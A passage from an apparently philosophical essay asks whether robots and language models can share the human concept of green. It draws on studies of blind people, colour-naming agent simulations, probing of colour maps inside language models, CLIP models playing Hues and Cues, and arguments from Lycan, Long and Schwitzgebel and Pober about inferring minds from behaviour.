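These studies are small, with about 20 blind people in each, but they make it very hard to deny that blind people have the public concepts of red and green. They know that colours are visible properties of things, which colours are alike, and how a thing's colour relates to its nature or purpose. They can also have practical reasons to care about colour. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, gives the example of a blind person who wants his shirt to match his trousers. If he asks a friend whether the shirt is green and she says yes, he has learned what he wanted to know.

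A follower of Peacocke can accept all these findings and still say that the blind man understands "green" only partially because, however much he knows about green, he can't judge by looking that something is green. But the friend's answer gave him the same information it would have given a sighted man in another room. It seems better to say that he has the public concept in full and lacks a way of applying it.

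Some evidence suggests that colour plays a smaller part in blind people's thinking. In a 2007 study described in The American Scholar, Connolly and colleagues asked people to pick the odd one out of three fruits or vegetables, such as a banana, a pineapple and a lime. Blind participants relied on colour less than sighted ones, even when they knew the colours. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* adds that most of them named the colours accurately but a few did not. For anyone who identifies a concept by its conceptual role, the weaker reliance on colour is a real difference. But a sighted greengrocer who sorts fruit by price would also ignore colour, and nobody would conclude that he had a different concept of yellow.

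### What blind people have that a robot may lack

If people who have never seen red can have the public concept of red, a robot doesn't lack the concept just because it has never had a sensation of red. But it may still need sensations of some kind. A blind person has felt heat, heard trumpets and smelled marigolds. When someone tells her that red is a quality people experience with their eyes, she knows what it is to experience a quality, and she can compare colours with sounds or temperatures. A robot that had never felt anything would have nothing to compare colours with.

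A person born blind also has a human brain. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reports that the part of the brain that handles vision in sighted people responds to language in people blind from birth, and that this response may help them understand difficult sentences. A robot may not learn from language in the same way. When Hauptman and colleagues gave their questions to a version of GPT-4 trained only on text, its answers resembled people's, but blind and sighted people's answers resembled each other more closely.

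In another respect, the colour-naming robot is better off than a blind person, who has to ask whether her shirt is green. The robot can look and apply the public concept for itself, and it can correct a sighted person who has misjudged the colour of a tie in the shop. A critic who grants blind people the concept can't deny it to the robot on the grounds that it has never seen green as we do. He has to argue either that the robot doesn't think, or that concepts require some feeling and the robot has never felt anything.

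## Colour words in actual robots and AI models

The colour-naming robot is imaginary, but researchers have built machines that do some of what it does. Some get colours from a camera or pictures and have to connect them with words. Others have learned colour words only from text.

### Machines that invent their own colour words

In 1999 the Belgian AI researcher Luc Steels and his colleagues started the Talking Heads experiment. Two movable cameras faced a whiteboard with coloured shapes on it, and a separate program, called an agent, controlled each camera. One agent picked a shape and produced a word for it, and the other had to work out which shape the word meant. The agents started with no words and had to invent them. They could travel over the internet to similar cameras in other cities, so words could spread from one place to another.

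In experiments like this, agents may mean different things by a word for a long time without any sign of it. *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language* (Steels and Belpaeme, 2005) gives the example of a word that could mean either bright or yellow. If the brightest thing in view is usually also the only yellow thing, agents with either meaning will mostly guess correctly. Steels and Belpaeme compare this with Quine's rabbit, but it is an easier problem, because a bright blue object fits one meaning and not the other, so the agents can find out that they disagree once one turns up.

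Their 2005 study dealt only with colour. Its agents were simulated, but its colours came from spectrometer measurements of the light that 1,269 real colour chips reflect at each wavelength. The simulation converted each measurement into three CIELAB coordinates, which give the colour's lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between yellow and blue. Distances between colours in CIELAB are meant to match how different the colours look to people.

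An agent's colour category has one or more typical colours on this map. Leaving aside a weight that grows with successful use, a category with one typical colour responds to a chip with strength exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the chip's distance from the typical colour and σ is 10. The response is 1 for an exact match, 0.61 at a distance of 10 and 0.01 at a distance of 30. The agent puts each chip in the category that responds most strongly. Its categories therefore have clear centres and gradual edges, as human ones do.

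One round of the guessing game goes like this:

1. Two agents see the same four chips, and only the speaker knows which one it has to name.
2. The speaker looks for a category that fits this chip and none of the others. If it has none, the round fails.
3. The speaker produces the word it associates most strongly with that category, or invents one by combining syllables.
4. If the hearer has the word, it points to the chip that best fits the category it associates with the word. If the word is new to it, the speaker points to the right chip, and the hearer attaches the word to a category that singles out that chip.
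5. If the hearer pointed to the right chip, both agents strengthen the link they used and weaken its rivals. If it pointed to the wrong one, they weaken the link, the speaker shows the right chip, and the hearer adjusts its category.

Steels and Belpaeme compared this with two conditions in which the agents had no words. In one, each agent practised alone at finding a category that singled out one chip from three others. In the other, agents couldn't learn, but the half of the population that did best at this task passed on its categories, with random changes, to the next generation. The table shows how much agents' categories differed, on a scale where 0 means identical. The ranges come from five populations in each condition.

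| How the agents got their categories | Difference within a population | Difference between populations |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent learned alone | 9.2–9.8 | 10.1–11.3 |
| Agents inherited them | 0.05–0.4 | 3.7–6.3 |
| Agents learned them while playing the guessing game | 0.3–0.55 | 3.8–6.1 |

In all three conditions the agents became good at telling the chips apart. But those that learned alone ended up with different categories from one another, although they had identical "eyes" and learned from the same set of chips. The guessing game made the categories within a population almost identical. Hearers chose the right chip in up to 90 per cent of rounds, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. Newcomers picked up the local words and categories, provided that they didn't arrive too quickly. Two populations that never met developed different ones.

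To test whether more natural colours would push all agents towards the same categories, Steels and Belpaeme replaced the chips with 25,000 dots of colour from photographs of plants, animals and landscapes, or with as many from photographs of streets and buildings. Agents that learned alone from these colours became more alike, but they still differed. Natural colours didn't lead to especially human categories either. When a standard statistical method sorted colours into 11 groups, the groups' correlation with human colour categories was 0.62 for natural scenes, 0.58 for urban ones and 0.56 for colours drawn at random.

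If these simulations are a guide, a robot that learned about colours on its own, or only from other robots, would probably not arrive at our category of green, even with a camera that matched our eyes. It would have to learn the word from people, or from something that had learned it from people.

### Success without the same categories

In one of the commentaries the journal printed with the study, the psychologist Stephen Cowley argued that Steels and Belpaeme had taken shared categories for granted. He thought agents only need to relate a word to what they currently sense in a way that works, and he called shared meaning a "(valuable) fiction".

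He was right that successful communication doesn't require the same categories. If only one of four chips is anything like red, two agents will pick the same chip even if one counts pink and orange as red and the other doesn't. Similarly, a robot may always fetch the right cup from a shelf of four and still draw the line between green and blue in a different place from us. But the agents' categories in this simulation did become nearly the same, so it seems too strong to call the sharing a fiction. The best way to check whether categories match is to compare the names given to borderline shades. These shades also explain some of the agents' remaining failures, because different agents may name them differently. Steels and Belpaeme compare this to people arguing about the colour of a shirt.

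In his commentary, David Bimler pointed out that the game leaves out how colours are related, which people also convey when they talk about colours, for instance that red and green are opposites. He cited a 1978 study by Jameson and Hurvich of people with only two kinds of cone in their eyes. When these people arranged coloured samples by similarity, they put red and green ones next to each other as the most alike. Yet they knew that "red" and "green" are opposites, which they must have learned from other people.

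The simulated agents can't learn such a thing. An agent can have one word for red and another for green, but it can't conclude that a chip that's red all over isn't green. Alexa Bódog and three colleagues made a similar criticism. They compared the agents' words to animals' calls for food or danger, because the agents can't combine words to say anything new. The agents are therefore much more like Sellars's parrot than the child with the crayons. Their success shows that a machine can learn, at least roughly, which things a colour word applies to and can adjust its use to other speakers. It doesn't show that the machine has a concept of green, and Steels and Belpaeme didn't claim that it does.

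The agents also had an easier task than a robot in a shop. Stephen Grossberg, another commentator, objected that the light reaching an eye from a single surface doesn't determine what colour people see, because lighting and surroundings matter too. The agents received clean measurements of one chip at a time, so they never faced the necktie seller's problem of a blue tie that looks green indoors.

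### A robot arm that pushes coloured blocks

Robot arms have learned to act on everyday colour words. Lynch, Wahid and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Language*, trained a robot arm to push coloured blocks around a table in response to instructions in ordinary English. The blocks included a red moon and a blue moon, so shape alone didn't always identify the right one. They reported a success rate of 93.5 per cent on 87,000 different instructions.

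This is evidence about extension, because an arm that confused red with blue would often push the wrong moon. But the blocks had only a few strong colours, so the arm could have succeeded with a category of red that was much wider or narrower than ours. The overall figure also covers shapes, places and directions, so we can't tell from it how many failures were mistakes about colour. The arm could only move, so nobody could ask it whether a block that was red all over might also be green.

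### People who divide colours differently

Each simulated population developed its own colour categories, and human communities also differ in theirs. Steels and Belpaeme note that many cultures have a single category for blue and green. Even speakers of the same language agree more about the best example of a colour than about where the colour ends. In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay argued that these best examples are the same in every language. Jules Davidoff and others later found substantial differences between English speakers and the Berinmo of Papua New Guinea, and researchers still disagreed about the evidence when the simulations appeared.

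People's eyes also differ. According to Steels and Belpaeme, between 15 and 20 per cent of white women have genes that could give them a fourth kind of cone. They argued that since no two cameras are exactly alike either, robots need a way to reach agreement despite sensing things differently, as people evidently do.

Davidoff and Claudio Luzzatti, in their commentary on the study, described how children's mistakes change when they learn colour words. The Himba, a people whose language has five colour terms, use the same word for navy blue and black. Before learning any colour words, both Himba and English children confuse navy blue with purple, which looks similar. Afterwards, Himba children confuse navy blue with black, while English children confuse it with royal blue.

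Davidoff and Luzzatti went on to argue that nobody can sort colours into categories without names for them. Their evidence was that some patients who lose their colour words after brain damage also lose the ability to sort. One patient, LEW, looked for an identical match for each sample. When he couldn't find one, he reluctantly put the sample with the nearest match, and sometimes continued until everything was in one pile. The conclusion seems too strong, because infants and birds respond to colours by category without words for them.

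Speakers of a language with a single word for green and blue can see that grass and sky differ, but they may have no word that expresses our concept of green. "The human concept of green" therefore has to mean the concept that speakers of English, and of languages with a similar word, express by "green", not one that every human community has a word for. A robot that grew up among the Himba and used their five words perfectly would at most share their colour concepts, and it would be unfair to mark it down for not sharing ours.

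### How to find a colour map inside a language model

A language model that has learned only from text can't point to a colour chip, but researchers can look for a map of colours inside it. The model represents each fragment of text by a long list of numbers, which it recalculates in a series of stages called layers. Researchers can treat each list as the coordinates of a point and measure the distances between the points for "red", "orange" and "green". If red is closer to orange than to green both in the model and on the CIELAB map, the two agree on that comparison. Researchers can check many pairs of colours to find out how well the two maps match overall.

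Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, made this comparison for models trained only on text. They found a significant match, which was better for warm colours, such as red and yellow, than for cool ones. The text must therefore contain some information about which colours look alike. This is less surprising given that blind people know the same relations.

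Five years later, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, asked whether such a map is the same in every language and whether it follows perception. They gave six models names that people had written for particular colours, drawn from two collections. One has 8,521 descriptions in ten languages, most of them plain, such as "dark green". The other has 21,364 names in six languages, and these are more fanciful, such as "garden's darkest night".

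For each layer, Loyola and colleagues calculate how similar every pair of colours is in the model and how similar the same pair is on the CIELAB map. They use the bell-shaped formula from the guessing game, exp(−d²/2σ²), with σ set to the median distance in each space. This gives two tables of similarities. They subtract the averages from each table, scale both to the same overall size, multiply the matching entries and add up the results. A score of 1 means the two tables have exactly the same pattern, while unrelated patterns score close to 0. To compare English with Korean, they do the same with two tables from the same model, one for each language.

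The match with perception was weak, with scores between 0 and about 0.2 on the two collections of names. It was usually best in the early layers and fell by about 80 per cent before the last layer, where the model predicts the next word. The match between languages was much stronger. The average score for pairs of languages was between 0.56 and 0.71 at the start, depending on the model, and between 0.29 and 0.56 by the last layer. So the models arranged colours in partly the same way across languages, but the arrangement didn't closely match how colours look.

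### Why languages can agree with each other and not with the eye

Two people could show the same combination if they had never seen a map of Europe and had learned its geography from railway timetables, one in French and one in Polish. They would agree that Paris is closer to London than to many smaller towns in France, which is correct for journey times, because the trains to London are faster, but wrong for distance in miles.

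Loyola and colleagues suggest that a language model's early layers pick up phrases such as "sky blue" and "blood red", which connect colour words with things that have those colours. Speakers of many languages write about skies and blood, so colour words appear near similar words in their texts. Some of the agreement across languages may have nothing to do with colour, since related languages also share pieces of words. Later layers help predict the next word, and for that task the fact that "navy" often comes before "officer" may matter more than the fact that navy blue is almost black.

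The kind of name also made a large difference. The best scores were between 0.31 and 0.41 for English descriptions that contained a basic colour word, such as "bright red", and between 0.07 and 0.10 for those that didn't, such as "dull teal". Some of this difference comes from the names themselves. The fanciful collection includes a colour called "petite amie", French for girlfriend, and no French speaker could guess the colour from the name. Loyola and colleagues compared the models with the colours themselves, not with people who had read only the names, so we don't know how well a person would have done.

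A model can retain information about colour even when the overall match is weak. In a further test, Loyola and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal numbers whether a described colour was warm or cool. At the best layer of one model, it was right 96.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A model can keep warm and cool colours apart in one small respect even though most of the distances between its points depend on grammar, spelling and subject matter.

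Loyola and colleagues also report that the classifier did better in the layers that matched CIELAB more closely, with a correlation of 0.70 for one model on one collection of names. But only 12.5 per cent of the 120 such correlations they calculated were statistically significant, so the link is much less certain than it would seem from that one result.

Even a perfect match would tell us about relations between colours and not about extension. As with blind people's knowledge of the colour wheel, a model could have "red" where green should be and still get nearly the same score. (It might drop a little, because the space of colours that people can see isn't perfectly round.)

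The six models in this study were also small and fairly old. They have 2 to 9 billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024. Five of them, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, had learned only from text, while the sixth, PaliGemma2, had also learned from pictures. Much stronger models existed by the time the study appeared in October 2026, and its results may not hold for them.

### Playing Hues and Cues

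Models that learn from pictures with captions have a more direct connection to colours. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, tested 162 of these models with a board game in which players guess the colour that someone has in mind from a verbal clue. The board has 480 squares, each a different colour. In the study's version, people and models received a word, such as "banana" or "rage", and chose the square that suited it best.

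All 162 models are of the type that began with OpenAI's CLIP. They turn a text and a picture into two lists of numbers and measure how well the lists match. To play the game, a model compares the word with each of the 480 colours and picks the best match. The human players were 325 volunteers, nearly all Spanish speakers, who played online. The researchers left out nine who said they were colour-blind. Each volunteer saw 15 of the 100 words, and every word received at least 20 human answers.

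Alabau-Bosque and colleagues plotted people's answers to each word on a chart of colours and drew an ellipse that should contain 95 per cent of them. A model failed on a word if its choice fell outside the ellipse. They tested people in the same way, by leaving out one person's answer and checking it against everyone else's. The table gives the failure rates for the ten MobileCLIP models, which often did best, and the 94 models that follow OpenAI's original design.

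| Kind of word | People | MobileCLIP | Original design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| Animals | 16% | 9% | 21% |
| Minerals | 15% | 4% | 13% |
| Popular culture | 20% | 21% | 29% |

Some models therefore failed less often than people did. One person may imagine a dark emerald and another a pale one, and the more unusual answers count as failures. A model that always chooses a colour near the middle of the range of human answers will rarely fail, and no human player does this as consistently. So the lower failure rate doesn't mean that these models know the colour of an emerald better than people do.

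In a second test, the researchers took each model's five best colours and compared their average with the human average. The models did much worse, with failure rates of 21 to 71 per cent depending on the kind of word and model. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues conclude that models miss the secondary associations people have, such as a second colour that suits the word. But their test compares only averages, so it can't show whether the models' answers were spread like people's.

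For wheat, people chose an orange shade, but the models' most frequent choice was green. For ruby, it was pink instead of red. For apple, toad and rage, it was the same square, which the study classes as blue. The models probably chose this square when they had no clear colour for a word, so the result doesn't show that they had learned that apples are blue. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues describe the square as the greyest on the board, and many models also chose it for meaningless strings of letters.

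As a control, the researchers gave each model 16 items with no colour of their own, including numbers, words like "the" and invented words like "Glimborp". In the paper's table, 44 of the 162 models repeatedly chose one strong colour for these items, although another passage classifies the models differently. A model that answers "blue" to nonsense will also answer "blue" to "winter", and will seem to agree with people even though its answer doesn't depend on the word. The imagined robot could pass some tests in the same way, for example by saying "green" whenever it was unsure in a garden, where many things are green.

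The game tests which colours people associate with things, which isn't quite the same as testing which things they would apply a colour word to. People's answers also depend on their culture. The Spanish-speaking players overwhelmingly chose yellow for "tractor" because of a popular song about a yellow one, although real tractors are often red or green. A model that chose red would have failed, but that wouldn't show that it had a different concept of red. Failures with ruby and wheat are stronger evidence of a problem, because rubies and wheat have fairly constant colours and the models' training data must have included many pictures of them.

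A success also leaves much unsettled, because these models only match words with pictures. They can't produce statements such as "an apple might be green" or "a green apple isn't red". Alabau-Bosque and colleagues left models that can give worded answers to questions about pictures for future work, so their results don't show how today's best-known AI assistants would perform.

### What comes to mind

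A system might apply a word correctly and know how it relates to other words, but still think about the subject quite differently from us. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, looked for such differences in 21 language models, including some of the strongest of early 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4. Stronger models have appeared since, and the results may not apply to them.

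The study is mainly about abstract concepts, such as justice and art. People can't point at justice as they can at a lime, but when they think about art, they may picture a colourful painting or remember how they felt at a concert. Chlapanis and colleagues gave the models 293 abstract nouns from an earlier experiment with people and asked for four properties, situations or associations for each. They sorted the answers into four groups: things one can sense or do, feelings and other inner states, social matters, and mere associations between words.

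The models gave many more word associations than people and far fewer feelings. Chlapanis and colleagues tested whether models and people made the same kinds of association with the same words by calculating a correlation for each of the four groups and averaging them. The best model reached 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 for people. Larger models didn't do reliably better. A second experiment, with different words and groups, gave a similar result, 0.33 compared with 0.91. The models resembled each other more than they resembled people, even when different companies made them.

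The difference was much smaller in another experiment, where the researchers asked more direct questions. The models rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they related each of 751 nouns to colour, taste, emotion and 11 other things. The best model's average correlation with human ratings was 0.76, compared with about 0.89 between people, and larger models generally did better. So a model may rate "art" as related to emotion when asked directly, but leave emotion out when asked what comes to mind.

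If the concept of art includes whatever people naturally associate with art, the models don't quite share it. But that standard may be too strict, even for people. The figure of 0.97 is an estimate of how well two groups of people would agree, and one person's answers would match a group's much less closely. Green brings different things to mind for a botanist and a five-year-old, but both have the concept. Similarly, a judge who thinks only of courts and statutes when asked about justice still knows what the word means.

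## Behaviour learned from people, and evidence from inside the system

People can agree about a machine's score on a colour test and still disagree about what the score means. Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists arguing over a table and a formula that each predict how far objects fall. Dr Benchmark thinks that predicting falls well is at least part of understanding them, and so prefers the table, which scored higher. Dr Decode thinks a score is only indirect evidence of understanding, and prefers the formula because it represents how distance depends on time.

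The same two views are possible about the robot. If using "green" correctly constitutes having the concept, then a robot that would always use the word correctly has the concept. If correct use is only evidence, we also have to ask what else could have produced it. Block's look-up machine is a good reason for taking the second view, and AI researchers often seem to take it in practice. As Chen and colleagues point out, a researcher whose program does well on a set of reasoning problems usually claims that it can reason, not just that it can solve those problems. Researchers also test programs on cases unlike any in their training, such as familiar objects seen from odd angles, and often treat failure on these as a failure to understand. They are using the score as evidence of a wider ability or a certain inner structure.

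### An android called Harry

Correct behaviour can be very good evidence of a mind. William Lycan's imaginary android, Harry, looks human and can do whatever a talented American adult of the late twentieth century could do. In *Qualitative Experience in Machines*, Lycan argued that we have as much evidence that Harry has a mind as we have for anyone else. We ordinarily judge by how others behave in their circumstances, and Harry behaves as a person would in all of them. Lycan called this evidence defeasible, meaning that further facts could outweigh it. If you learn that a groaning man is rehearsing a play, his groans no longer give you reason to think he is in pain. But Lycan thought that anyone who denies that Harry has a mind must produce a fact that outweighs the evidence.

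He supported the argument with two more cases. In one, we watch a videotape of humanlike creatures that may come from another planet and have very different insides. If they behaved just as people do, we would credit them with minds without hesitation. In the other, a virus attacks the nervous system of a woman called Henrietta, and surgeons replace her nerve cells a few at a time with tiny devices that do the same jobs. By the end she has no living nerve cells, but she talks, writes poems and describes what she sees exactly as before. Anyone who thinks she no longer has an inner life has to say at which operation she lost it.

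Lycan was defending the claim that machines can have feelings, which is more controversial than the claim that they can have concepts. He remarked that some philosophers would readily grant that Harry has beliefs, since he stores and uses information about his surroundings, but would still doubt that he feels anything. Henrietta's case is especially persuasive about concepts. She learned the word "green" in the ordinary way, as a child, from people and leaves, and it is hard to see why a new part that does exactly what the old one did should make her forget what the word means.

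Douglas Long expanded his reply to Lycan in *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010). He denied that Harry's behaviour is the same as ours in the relevant sense. An actor may sob as convincingly as a widower, but grief doesn't cause his sobs, and Long thought Harry was likewise only a puppet with electronic strings. He argued that people's behaviour expresses thoughts and feelings because it comes from needs and interests they develop as living things, while Harry's comes from his engineers' purposes. They could program him to recharge his battery and to become aggressive if anyone stopped him, but Long maintained that only they would care whether he ran smoothly.

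Long objected that Harry isn't alive, not that Harry is artificial. Lycan had also imagined Hubert, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being that scientists built from synthetic cells. Long accepted that Hubert could have a mind, provided the cells formed a growing, working organism.

He was right that two performances can look alike but have different causes. But the actor resembles the widower only for an evening, and anyone who followed him home would soon notice the difference, whereas Harry behaves like a person in every circumstance. Long's requirement is also easier to accept for pain or fear than for the thought that a leaf is green.

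Robinson, who also commented on *Qualitative Experience in Machines*, found a different gap in Lycan's argument. He pointed out that we don't judge whether others have minds by behaviour alone, because even a child knows that other people are made as she is and can expect the same causes to have the same effects in them. He was therefore unsure what an octopus feels, if anything, when it is cut, although octopuses are clever and avoid whatever has hurt them. We don't have this evidence about Harry, so our total evidence that he has a mind is weaker than our evidence about each other, even if his behaviour is just as good as ours.

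*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) makes an argument close to Lycan's. If we credit people with consciousness because of their performance, it seems inconsistent to deny it to a machine that matches them on every measure anyone can apply. But the paper acknowledges that an extremely sophisticated program without consciousness might explain the machine's performance just as well. Knowing how the machine came to behave like a person helps us judge between these explanations.

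### Speech copied from speakers

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, think that a machine's origin can make a large difference to what we can infer from its behaviour. They argue that if an alien stepped out of a spaceship and greeted you, it would be reasonable to assume that it was conscious, but that it would not be reasonable to assume this of a social robot designed to imitate people, even if the robot behaved in equally sophisticated ways.

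They trust the alien because we shouldn't assume that we are special. They suppose that species capable of complex communication, cooperation and planning have evolved, or will evolve, at least a thousand times in the observable universe. It would be strangely lucky if ours were the only conscious one. On this view, Lycan was right about the creatures on the videotape. But the robot's makers gave it humanlike behaviour to affect an audience, which explains why it seems conscious, whether or not it is.

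In an earlier draft of the paper, Schwitzgebel and Pober describe mimicry as a relation between a model, a mimic and a receiver. The mimic has some feature because that feature resembles one of the model's, and the receiver responds to the resemblance. One of their examples is a toy that says "hello". A neighbour who says "hello" has probably noticed you, but from the toy's "hello" you learn only that somebody has switched it on.

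Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch raised a related difficulty in 2023, often called the gaming problem. A language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing can produce many of the signs that people take as evidence of feeling, whether or not it feels anything. A crab that nurses an injured claw didn't learn to do so from descriptions of people in pain, but a language model that complains may have.

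Both arguments are about consciousness, but they also apply to some extent to concepts. Human writing contains many statements that grass is green, so a language model producing one is poor evidence that it has any idea what green is. Schwitzgebel and Pober themselves discuss a case about what ChatGPT knows rather than what it feels.

However, as Block noticed about intelligence, having a concept is harder to fake than having a feeling. An actor who has to play a Georgian among real Georgians, without a script, will need to learn Georgian. A recording is enough to copy a few of the things people say about colours, but to copy everything they do with colour words, including with new objects and new sentences, a machine would have to tell colours apart, recognise which ones exclude each other and allow for bad light. If having the concept of green consists in abilities like these, or in the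 part that "green" plays in perception, inference and action, a good enough mimic would have the concept, so long as it didn't look up its answers. But if having the concept also requires recognising green by how it looks in experience, the mimicry argument is as strong as before.

Real AI systems imitate people imperfectly. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reports that some people attribute language models' success on complex tasks to humanlike capacities, while others attribute it to shallow pattern matching. Both views could be partly right, because a single system might reason about traffic lights but only repeat what people say about flamingos.

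Pober and Schwitzgebel (2024) add in their slides that their arguments don't apply to AI that isn't built on mimicry. A robot might fit this description if it learned to pick tomatoes by trial and error and its trainers rewarded it for bringing back ripe ones, not for sounding human. Its picking would then be better evidence that it grasps colour than anything it had learned to say by imitating people.

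### What a correct answer is worth

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that before any testing we think there is a 20 per cent chance that a system has the concept of green. We then ask it ordinary questions, such as what colour grass is. If it has the concept, it has a 95 per cent chance of answering correctly. But it has learned from so much human writing that it would have a 90 per cent chance even without the concept.

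Suppose 1,000 systems like this take the test. Of the 200 that have the concept, 190 pass, and of the 800 that lack it, 720 pass. So 190 of the 910 that pass have the concept, and passing raises the probability that a system has it by only about one percentage point, from 20 to 21 per cent. If a harder test were passed by the same 190 systems with the concept but by only 1 per cent of the others, or 8 systems, then 190 of the 198 that passed would have the concept, or about 96 per cent.

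If a system without the concept passes with probability q, then the probability that a system that passes has the concept is (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × q). The table gives this probability for three values of q, along with the probability that a system that fails has the concept.

| Chance of passing without the concept | Probability of having it after a pass | Probability of having it after a failure |
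|---|---|---|
| 90% | 21% | 11% |
| 50% | 32% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 96% | 1.2% |

A hard test can turn into the test in the middle row if its questions get into developers' training text. Chen and colleagues mention Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. If developers train a system to do well on a colour test, its score on that test becomes worse evidence of anything else.

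Asking more questions of the same kind helps little. Even if the results were independent, a system would have to pass 26 tests like the first one to raise the probability from 20 per cent to more than 50. The results wouldn't be independent, because a system that has learned what people say about grass has probably also learned what they say about limes.

The same reasoning explains why the nursery teacher needed only twenty crayons. A child hasn't had billions of sentences to learn from, so he would be very unlikely to name them all correctly without the concept of green. His correct answers are therefore strong evidence that he has the concept, while the same answers from a language model may be weak evidence. This is a problem for applying Lycan's argument to AI systems that developers have trained to talk like people, because equal behaviour gives equal support for a mind only if it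 would be equally unlikely without one.

The conclusion also depends on the starting probability, which should reflect what we know about how the system works. Robinson's point that other people are made as we are is a reason to start much higher for a child than for a robot. Someone who gave the robot a 1 per cent chance of having the concept would raise that to only about 49 per cent after it passed the hard test.

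### Tests that a copy would fail

A good test is therefore one that a system with the concept would nearly always pass and a system without it would nearly always fail. Asking what colour bananas are is a bad test, because the robot could repeat what people have said about them. A better test uses objects that nobody has described. A tester could paint eight identical cups different colours and ask the robot for the green one, then rearrange them and ask for another colour. A robot that chose at random would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of being right four times in a row. If the robot succeeded, luck would be an unlikely explanation, and it could not have relied on descriptions of the cups. Sellars's sorting machine might also pass, however, so the tester also needs to find out what the robot can infer.

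Testing a system on new combinations of familiar words can reveal failures that don't appear with the combinations it was trained on. In *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) trained a simple simulated agent to find places on a 10-by-10-unit map. Each command named one of two landmarks, RED or BLUE, and one of four directions, so RED WEST meant the point one unit west of the red landmark. Quigley and Maynard left two of the eight commands, BLUE EAST and RED WEST, out of the training. The agent succeeded with BLUE EAST but failed with RED WEST, ending up 0.58 units from the right place when the limit was 0.5.

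Yet the agent interpreted each of the six words on its own to within 0.1 units. If it had added its interpretations of RED and WEST, it would have succeeded. A tester who tried only the six commands from training would have seen no failures. The colour words were only names of landmarks, so the experiment doesn't show whether a machine can have the concept of red. The method would work just as well, though, for phrases like "dark green violin".

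Changing the lighting helps distinguish a robot that judges the colours of surfaces from one that only reports the light reaching its camera. The tester could put a lime and a white card under a red lamp and ask what colour they are, how they look now and how they would look outdoors. Books contain general remarks about coloured light but no description of what this lamp does to this card. She should also test people, who misjudge colours in strange lighting too. Chen and colleagues cite the philosopher Cameron Buckner's complaint that researchers often compare machines with an idealised human.

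Invented colour words are useful because the training text contains nothing about them. Suppose the tester defines "mip" as light green or light blue. She can then ask for a mip cup, and ask whether a mip cup could be red all over, whether every green cup is mip, and what colour a mip cup is if it isn't blue. The test would be weaker if "mip" just meant green, because a system could substitute "green" and repeat what people say about green things.

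Finally, the tester can see how the robot responds to corrections, including false ones. If she insists that a lime is red, a robot with the concept should look again and disagree, or suspect that something is wrong with the light. A system that has learned to please people may just agree with her. Chen and colleagues mention that this tendency, known as sycophancy, can hide a lack of understanding. She could also secretly put a yellow filter over the robot's lens and later tell it that its last answer was wrong. A robot with the concept should then reconsider every judgement it has made since the filter went on, not only the last one. A system that had only learned to imitate human apologies would apologise without revising any of its judgements.

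A failure on one of these tests isn't conclusive either. Chen and colleagues note that poor performance can hide an ability that would show under other conditions. A robot with a poor camera may fail under the red lamp for much the same reason that a short-sighted person can't read a distant sign.

### Reading inner states and changing them

The tester can also ask an engineer to examine the robot's internal workings, an option the nursery teacher doesn't have with the child. *Meaning without reference in large language models* argues that for language models, only this kind of examination can settle the matter. It holds that meaning comes from conceptual role, which depends on how a system's inner states relate to each other. We can't tell what those relations are from the training text and task alone. On this view, a system could learn by predicting human speech and still end up with states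 that play the same role as ours. Butlin, by contrast, relied on the training task to decide what a system's states could represent.

The simplest way to inspect a system is to read information out of it. Loyola and colleagues did this by training a classifier, known as a probe, to tell warm colours from cool ones using a model's inner numbers. An engineer could train a probe to tell from the robot's inner numbers whether it is looking at something green or blue. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the numbers carry information about that difference.

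Chen and colleagues describe a language model trained on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers used probes to recover the state of the board from inside the model, which suggests that it kept track of the pieces and didn't just learn which moves tend to follow others. Another system predicted taxi routes well, but the street map that researchers reconstructed from its predictions contained impossible streets. So a closer look can also reveal that a system understands less than its score suggests.

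But a successful probe isn't strong evidence of a concept. The same engineer could train a probe to detect green in the raw pixels from the robot's camera, and nobody thinks the camera has the concept of green. Quigley and Maynard add that a probe is part of the investigators' equipment, not the system. Its success doesn't show that the robot uses the numbers as the probe does.

The engineer can test what an inner state does by changing it and observing the robot's behaviour. In Putnam's robots, flip-flop 72 is on when they see something red. Suppose the engineer holds this switch on while a robot looks at an unripe, green tomato. If the robot says "red" but still puts the tomato in the green crate, the switch controls the word and not much else. But the robot might say "red", use the red crate, deny that the tomato is green and predict that it will taste sweet, while still judging its size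 and shape correctly. The switch would then have much the same effects as a person's belief that the tomato is red. In a look-up robot, by contrast, changing one entry changes only one response.

Quigley and Maynard ran an experiment of this kind on their map-reading agent, but they changed how it handled directions, not colour words. They disabled the mechanism that takes account of the second word in a command and retried all eight commands. The agent had succeeded with seven of them before and now succeeded with none. They measure the mechanism's contribution as the success rate with it on minus the success rate with it off, which here is 7/8 − 0 = 0.875. A similar experiment on colour words would replace the agent's inner state for RED with its state for BLUE and check that it goes to the other landmark whatever direction follows.

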